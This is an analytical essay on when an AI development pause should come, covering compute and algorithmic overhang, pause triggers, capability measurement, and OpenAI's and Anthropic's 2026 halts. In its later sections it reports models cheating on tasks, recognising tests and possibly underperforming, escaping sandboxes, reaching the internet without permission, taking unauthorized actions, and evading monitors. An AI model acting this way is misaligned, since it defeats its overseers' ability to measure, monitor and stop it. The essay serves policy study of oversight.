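| Flat spending, methods at half speed | 1.3x | 1.7x to 2.4x | 2x to 3x | about 4 months |

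ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. A thirtyfold step in compute therefore does not make a model thirty times as capable, and the last column better shows how large the jump would feel. By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay like Anthropic's stores up at most a factor of 1.5 in compute.

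The jump would also take time. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A run many times larger would take at least as long unless the company had many more chips, and engineers who had not trained at full scale for a year would make mistakes. Inspectors who knew about the run could watch it and test partly trained versions. This would give people some warning, but it would not amount to steady progress, because nobody would have spent time using the intermediate models.

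### Can methods improve without large runs?

Alexander supposed in 2023 that a pause would slow algorithmic progress only slightly, because researchers would just have fewer big models on which to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It studies caps on the total number of operations a project may use and caps on the hardware it may own or run. Researchers can partly get around these caps by using operations more efficiently or running permitted hardware for longer, and the paper concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps at some levels might slow it, but those levels are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

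This suggests that a pause limited to the largest runs would leave most methods research going, so the first or third row of the table is closer to the truth than the others. The jump may be somewhat smaller than that implies, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and nobody could check during a pause. Some of what looked like a year of progress would fail in the first large run.

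AI agents, however, could make the jump larger. Agents like Chen's, which tried each idea on a single chip, could also search for ways to make models more capable, and a compute cap would hardly limit them. The smaller research Anthropic is continuing during its six-week delay will build up a little algorithmic overhang of this kind.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts asked what would happen if governments banned AI progress worldwide for five years and then lifted the ban completely. It looked for precedents in other technologies that have one extremely important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. If the input kept improving while people had stopped building the technology itself, an overhang should have caused very fast growth when they resumed. The post's summary of whether this happened is "No."

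There were two partial cases of catch-up. AI Impacts found some in land speed records, but it did not last, and few people put much effort into setting those records. The United States navy may also have caught up somewhat between the world wars. No other great power's navy did, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation and on how much of its income a country chooses to spend on it.

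Overhangs don't occur with every technology, so anyone who is certain of a jump after an AI pause needs a reason why AI is different. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so a better input doesn't help much until engineers learn how to use it. AI, the reader argued, may instead be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Developers have repeatedly improved language models by making a known kind of network larger, which supports this argument. It seems reasonable to expect more catch-up in AI than with ships or racing cars, but less than in the top row of the table.

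### Is the problem smaller later?

The anonymous researcher who argued for a conditional pause in 2023 thought overhang would matter less in a later pause, because progress would be slower by then. If frontier compute were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 5, a one-year pause would create much less overhang. Growth must slow at some point, because spending cannot keep nearly quadrupling every year.

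The slowdown that the 2023 argument relied on had not come by the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to a fifth, and in June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling at roughly every four months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. Epoch's index of capability across many benchmarks rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and has since climbed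 at a fairly steady rate.

If the growth rate stayed steady, a year's pause would create an equally large overhang, as a multiple, whenever it came. A late pause could still be worse, because developers would have more chips serving customers, and a company could move some of them to its next training run as well as buying new ones. AI would also be doing more of the research on methods, so algorithmic overhang would build up faster unless the pause covered that research too.

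In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that can be used to calculate some of these effects. It covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Because quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, research capacity doubles every year. Stronger AI models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period. At full speed, developers need about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and about three months for the rest.

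Suppose developers pause for a year at the start of this period. When they resume, they have four times the compute, work twice as fast as they would have at each level, and finish in about 11 months instead of 18. The overhang cancels most of the delay, so the 12-month pause puts off the end by only about five months. If they pause halfway up the scale instead, the end comes between ten and eleven months later than it would have without a pause, because there is much less progress left to speed up. Supporters of a late pause do not often make this point in its favour. However, a late pause also shortens the last half of the scale to a month and a half, compared with three months without a pause and about two after an early one, so people would have the least time to react when the models are most dangerous.

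Gan also attaches risks to the scenario, as illustrative inputs rather than estimates. With no pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan sets the value of safety research so that a year's pause at the start, with compute growth also stopped, lowers the chance to 40 per cent. If compute keeps growing during that pause, the chance is about 52 per cent, so overhang cancels about a third of the benefit. If the year's pause comes at the halfway point instead, the chance is about 65 per cent. The later pause helps less because half the danger in Gan's model comes from having powerful AI in use at all, so a company that holds a strong system for a year adds to the risk. Safety knowledge from an early pause lowers the danger at every later level of capability.

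That ranking depends heavily on Gan's assumption that researchers learn as much from a month of safety research on weak models as on strong ones, which rules out the main reason for waiting. In Gan's model, a late pause still needs a considerable gain in research quality just to offset the danger of keeping the strong models around.

A jump in capability can even reduce the risk, under assumptions that most people who worry about overhang would reject. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, includes a case where safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the compute stored during the pause lets developers move through the dangerous levels faster and spend fewer months at each. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance. Belrose would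 object that developers should avoid moving quickly through dangerous levels, since it leaves no time to notice and correct mistakes. The model cannot represent that objection in this case, because nobody learns anything however long they take.

### Lifting a pause slowly

The simplest remedy is to end the pause in stages. Belrose accepted that this would help but thought it could not solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. This is true if regulators intend to let developers catch up. If regulators raise the limit on training compute tenfold a year after a one-year pause, twice the recent fivefold growth, developers would need about 2.3 years to get back to the old trend. If regulators raise the limit only fivefold a year, training compute grows at its usual rate but stays a year behind the old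 trend, and developers keep using the extra chips to serve customers.

A schedule for releasing compute gradually is easy to calculate, but it would be hard to keep while companies own many more chips than they may use and can say exactly what they would gain by using them. Belrose doubted that governments would manage it. Barnett, as Astral Codex Ten summarised his view, feared that a long pause would either collapse and release the overhang at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain. A government that expected a large jump might also refuse to lift the pause. These dangers grow with the length of a pause, so they are a stronger objection to a long early pause than to a few months at the end, if a few months turn out to be enough. Regulators would also have to lower the limit on compute as methods improved, or developers could reach the next level of capability without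 exceeding it.

### Stopping the research as well

Other remedies aim to keep the overhang from forming. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause in which the government requires companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Researchers would struggle to test new methods with no chips left for experiments, so this rule would limit algorithmic overhang much better than a ban on big training runs. It would not limit compute overhang, and customers' payments would help finance more chips. The AI Futures Project describes the measure as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

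Fist and colleagues would act only after AI research had become automated enough to pose severe risks. Their proposal would then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Because this is a slowdown rather than a pause, capability would still grow, and developers would use it as it came instead of storing it.

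Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the broadest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. They argue that countries could also monitor the production of AI chips because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most of the chips, two or three factories probably make most of them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. If monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the parties could ban all production of new AI chips. The stock would then stop growing, and the existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years.

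Waiting makes chips harder to track. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, it is considerably easier to track new production than chips already sold and distributed. Untracked chips also make better training methods more dangerous, because there is more hardware on which people could use those methods unseen. If the stock keeps doubling every six months, as Gan supposes, a government that starts two years later will have 16 times as much to find.

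### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, and factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but omit or restrict operations needed for training. Holliday told Nautilus that the training pause might last about ten years, and that manufacturers could build the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards.

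The most extreme version is a chip with one approved model's design and weights built into the hardware. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because frontier models go out of date quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

As factories turned out more inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old ones. In the meantime they would have to find and register nearly all existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks a census is feasible because companies leave a long paper trail when they buy expensive equipment and write it off against tax. He also thinks large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince the world that they were all being used for something else. Controlling the supply of chips depends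 on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

This proposal deals with compute overhang more thoroughly than lifting a pause slowly would. After ten years, the world would have many chips, but hardly any that could train a frontier model. Companies would have to start producing training chips again, and because factories need time to increase output, frontier training would resume gradually even if regulators no longer insisted on it.

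A pause is weakest against algorithmic overhang, the improvement in training methods that builds up while large training runs are stopped. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as the pace of gains in training efficiency, and that cheating gets easier to hide as methods improve. If methods improved at half the speed of Epoch's lower estimate, they would become about 240 times as efficient in ten years. A developer could then train a model equal to Astra with about 400 chips in the time that 100,000 took in 2026. Progress would probably be slower than that with so few chips to try ideas on, but nobody has tested this. Eichengreen and his co-authors also want internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared, transparent work. These would keep science going, but algorithmic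 overhang could also build up there, where inspectors could see it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier survey of verification methods, rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and puts them one to four years away. Engineers could probably adapt some chips already sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training with little effort, so designers would have to make new chips deliberately bad at it. Other existing chips may already be unsuitable for training because they carry out operations in a fixed order. Engineers with a strong reason to train models would work hard to get around such limits.

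A government that waited to order these chips until it believed the danger was near could therefore go years without them, relying on inspections of the old chips in the meantime. Nobody has to stop training while the new chips are designed and tested, and people who want a late pause have as much reason to start that work now as people who want an early one.

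## Would anyone recognise the brink?

Governments could have the chips, the inspectors and a signed treaty ready and still not know when to pause. A late pause needs a sign that catastrophic danger is near but has not yet arrived. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so someone has to judge how near it is from measurements of how capable models are, how much AI speeds up AI research, and what has already gone wrong.

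### The signs and how people measure them

Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Testers at a company or a government institute give a model tasks that a dangerous system would need to do, such as breaking into a network or copying itself onto a rented server, and compare the number it completes with a threshold chosen beforehand. The tasks are usually simplified pieces of the real thing, so a model can pass many of them and still fail against real defences. A model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, and succeed later with better tools or more attempts.

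METR's time horizon measures a more general ability to do long tasks. According to a review on the personal blog emptysqua.re, METR has skilled people do each task, pays them extra for speed or success, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. METR fits a curve of how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

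The choice of a 50 per cent success rate matters a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A treaty that stopped development once AI could do a day's work would therefore start the pause if it used the 50 per cent rate, but not if it used the 80 per cent rate.

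Recursive self-improvement has two obvious measures. One is the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research, though people still supervise that work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The other is how fast models improve, compared with the pace before AI helped much. The two can diverge. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. So Anthropic could, without contradiction, report that share and find no sustained doubling of its pace.

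Incidents are the easiest sign for the public to understand, and they have done more than any test score to make a company stop. OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. But incidents provide evidence only after something has gone wrong. A model that was good at hiding its aims might cause no small incidents before a large one, so a year without incidents would be little evidence of safety.

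### The 2023 trigger in hindsight

The anonymous researcher who proposed a conditional pause in the 2023 debate also suggested a much simpler trigger than a percentage of subtasks. Development would pause once an agent passed ten or more of the ARC Evals tasks. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had published twelve tasks in the summer of 2023 related to whether an AI agent could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. That year's agents completed only the easiest. The researcher offered the rule as an answer to people who feared that a conditional pause would come too late, since an agent that could pass ten tasks would still be well short of a threat to humanity.

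METR moved on to larger sets of tasks, so the best later evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divided self-replication into 20 families of tasks, including renting computers, stealing a model's weights and keeping a copy running. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* at the end of 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

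Whether that would have triggered a pause depends on the wording. Ten tasks out of twelve is 83 per cent, close to the 80 per cent in the researcher's other version of the rule, but that version also required 80 per cent reliability. Passing a task more than half the time is enough on a loose reading of "passes" but not on the stricter one. By 2025 a regulator could reasonably have called a halt on the loose reading, while a company could have reasonably carried on under the strict one. In 2023 David Manheim replied to the researcher that AI was less than two years from setting off the remaining alarms, so the conditional pause might start sooner than the one Manheim was proposing.

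No government had adopted the rule, and no leading developer stopped training over these results. It's hard to say whether stopping would have been right. No AI has since copied itself across the internet and escaped control, so someone who wants a last-minute pause would count 2025 as a false alarm. A long halt then would also have come before the agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research existed. Someone who wants an early pause would answer that the world would have had an extra year with models that were merely worrying. Both would have to agree that the researcher's wide margin worked as intended, since the rule would have triggered a pause well before a catastrophe. That pause would also have come too early for most of the benefits people expect from a late one.

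### Tests that stop measuring

Since then the models have become too capable for some of the tests. METR considers its time-horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. Estimates below that already had large margins of error. Metavert gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6.

Cheating makes the measurement harder still. Some models find ways to get a task marked as solved without doing the work, and METR has to decide how to count those attempts. For one model it got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The longest estimate is about 25 times the shortest, a gap of between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's estimate of one doubling every four months. One argument for the shortest estimate is that a model that cheats has not shown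 that it can do the task, but a model that can get around its tests on tasks that long might be more dangerous than one that can't, which is an argument for the longest.

METR's figures also change when it improves its method. Moving to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay some measurements and that it may skip some releases. In early October, the latest update logged there was from 8 May. That is reasonable for a small nonprofit, but a treaty would need a measurement of every frontier model, preferably before the company used it.

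A different weakness of dangerous-capability tests is that models increasingly recognise them. In one OpenAI experiment, test awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because researchers can usually count only the cases where a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. A model that knows it is in a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of hacking skill. It has no obvious reason to fake a dangerous ability that would make its developer stop, so this kind of error only makes models look safer than they are. As test awareness rises, a reassuring result should therefore count for less, while an alarming one remains about as informative as before.

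Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, has a deeper objection to relying on tests. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026, he said that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, at which point existing experiments will stop being informative. To show how good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new area, he described a model from his time at Google DeepMind that was fairly good at not saying racist things when it answered factual questions. When researchers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

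If Irving is right, a government could learn from even a perfect measure of capability that the transition was close, but not whether it would go well. The measure would still help in deciding when to start a pause, but would be much less useful for deciding when to end one.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

The best test of whether people can recognise a sign as it happens came in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the baseline rate. Automation, as opposed to more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial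 part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The company can meet the threshold by either observing such a doubling or expecting one.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup above two seemed "plausible".

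Anthropic let METR study the question from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 staff and saw internal data on benchmarks, compute and unreleased models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

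The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from every developer. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

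METR also reviewed the August risk report itself, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one figure in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that it has been crossed.

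On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner rightly says that both can be true, since the safety document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about a trend.

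Earlier versions of the same filing are more relevant to a late pause. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Benchmark scores lag because a trend in them becomes visible only after the company has done the research and trained the models. If the threshold was crossed by mid-July, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

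Experts were also surprised. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Published estimates kept rising as newer models entered the data, from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic document to 1.7 in another and then 1.9 in METR's report. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this at all. Mowshowitz says that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise carried on at its old rate. The acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. It had completed three of these since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

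### Asking the researchers

Even the people doing the research might not recognise the brink. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In May 2026, METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it relied on was small, its questions were too coarse, and people are known to be bad at making such estimates.

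Counting output isn't much easier. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds sceptically to an earlier Anthropic claim. It takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely.

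These figures need not contradict each other. A programmer may finish a piece of code 12 times as fast and then wait as long as before for an experiment to run. But a trigger has to be based on one of them. By October, the threshold had been passed many times over according to staff opinion, but was still some way off according to the index that includes all developers.

There is also a conflict over who can see the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that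 the closer AI research gets to improving itself, the more reason a company has to hide the measurements a government would need. Inspectors could see them in confidence, as METR did, but a rival country would have to trust those inspectors.

### Two ways to be wrong

A trigger can fail by starting a pause when no catastrophe is near, or by not starting one when a catastrophe is near. Making the trigger more sensitive reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms.

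Pausing over a false alarm delays benefits such as new medicines and gives anyone who did not stop time to gain ground. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Irving is fairly unconcerned about the economic losses. He thinks that businesses have barely begun to learn how to use current models and would keep finding uses for them for years even if all new training stopped, though he admits that stronger models would do more. A false alarm may also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm, as critics of an early pause fear.

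If the people who fear human extinction are right, missing the warning signs could lead to extinction. A government that notices the danger a few months late, but still before the brink, loses only some of the time safety researchers could have used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above about 2 per cent. But if a government stopped each time the chance reached 2 per cent, about 49 of every 50 halts would turn out to be unnecessary, and each of those would look like a mistake to anyone who judged by results. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each test of a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of setting off the trigger by mistake, 12 such tests have a 46 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

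Even people who agree about every measurement can disagree about the trigger, because someone who thinks a missed alarm means extinction will accept dozens more false alarms than someone who thinks it means a serious but recoverable accident.

### How wide a margin?

Supporters of a late pause can reasonably answer much of this by saying that a trigger can sit well below the brink, so nobody has to find the brink exactly. Ten ARC Evals tasks were meant to provide such a trigger. A reader of the 2023 debate suggested an even lower bar, in which rudimentary attempts at deception would be enough to slow development further. Another argued that people get better at testing by repeating it, because they learn from each round how the scores relate to what models do in the real world, and that the results can persuade politicians who would never act on theory.

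However, the margin has to cover all the sources of delay and error combined. The dispute over how to score cheating alone accounts for about a year and a half of progress. Anthropic may have recognised its own acceleration four months late. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, though some of that would overlap with other delays. The margin must also cover the time needed to halt development. A cautious government relying on these instruments would want the trigger about two years before the brink.

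Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If he is right, a trigger with a two-year margin would have to start the pause almost immediately, so anyone who accepts both figures agrees in practice with Grace and Dickens. Irving himself said governments should slow AI down now, or preferably some time in the past. He also supports "last-minute temporary pauses", in which a company about to train a very dangerous model would stop for at least a few months and move resources to safety, but as one measure among several.

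But Irving also allows that progress might take 10 or 20 years. In that case the same trigger would not start a pause for most of a decade, and people would meanwhile have the benefits of better AI and better models to study. An early pause would begin now in either case. The advantage of a trigger over a date is that even a trigger with a wide margin starts a pause early only if danger is close. That advantage depends on measurements good enough to tell fast progress from slow, and the researchers with the most access to Anthropic could not agree in November on whether a threshold had been crossed in July.

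Supporters would also have to define the capability level they consider too dangerous, because a pause can't be timed to start two years before an unknown level. Business Standard notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has clearly defined the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy, and that no common method exists for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Regulators could avoid some of this problem by putting the burden of proof on developers, who could continue only while reliable tests showed that their models were below the limit. Under such a rule, a time-horizon limit of 16 hours would stop any model for which METR could no longer give a reliable figure. The model that scored 11, 71 or more than 270 hours would already have been too uncertain to pass.

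## How quickly could development be stopped?

The margin between a trigger and the brink has to cover the stopping time, which is the time from the decision to pause until frontier development has actually stopped. Grace argued against waiting because nobody can "pause on a dime". That is probably true of governments that would first have to pass a law or sign a treaty, but the events of 2026 suggest that a single company can halt its riskiest work within a day or so.

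### What has to stop, and who can stop it

Training is the obvious thing to stop, and stopping it is physically easy. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a company that shuts down a run loses only the work since the last copy and can resume later. This is true of both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results.

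However, if training stopped, companies could still use finished models to develop the next generation, as they sometimes do months before releasing those models to the public. A pause meant to stop progress would have to cover that internal use, along with smaller research experiments. It might also have to cover testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills, so a pause on training alone would not have prevented the attack.

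Inside a company, the chief executive can order all of this, and sometimes much more junior staff can too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new rules. Automated monitors watch all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and they should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitors notice the problem, the activity should therefore stop within about an hour. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according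 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Governments have no comparable way to stop development quickly. According to Business Standard, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but do not limit how quickly models can improve themselves. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market, which would stop sales but not training. Governments may also depend on companies to tell them what is happening. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows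 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, citing both the attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

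OpenAI held its largest planned RL run for longer, until it judged that it had met new safety and security requirements, which it had written itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. So stopping took very little time, but making it safe to restart took weeks. The added monitoring is also a lasting burden, using roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors.

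In September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a model reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training again, and this time it also stopped using its frontier models internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the date RL training and internal use resumed, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some of them got out of their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which agents run code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed.

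Some of these weaknesses were presumably there in August, when OpenAI decided it was safe to restart its largest run. If so, its first exit condition was too easy to meet. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous model might be able to exploit a more difficult route. A company can also only switch off what is still on its own computers. If a model has copied itself elsewhere, stopping it could take a very long time or be impossible.

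Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because Anthropic was postponing a run it had not yet started, and no incident triggered the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time.

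Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. UA.News adds that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei also announced an experimental rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic may use it internally for safety and security work but not for research that would make later models more capable.

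Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original date in November and will not see the run begin, and the company decides when the exit condition has been met. The commentary accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company told investors in a filing of 26 October that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The public therefore heard about the delay first in a prospectus and then, five weeks later, as a safety measure. OpenAI likewise disclosed on 23 October that it had ended its September pause on 1 October. Rivals would not trust reports like these if their own restraint depended on them.

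### Promises to stop

These halts were voluntary, and Anthropic had already dropped the best-known promise to halt. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it removed this commitment in February 2026. In a passage that Axios quoted in part, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Under the revised policy, Anthropic does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

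The argument is serious, and Shulman made much the same point about early voluntary pauses. It counts most against a late pause. When the danger is near, several companies would probably be within months of each other, and each would have its strongest reason to keep going. A company that promises to stop only when it is well ahead has promised nothing about that situation. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe development is a statement of intent and includes no test that outsiders could apply.

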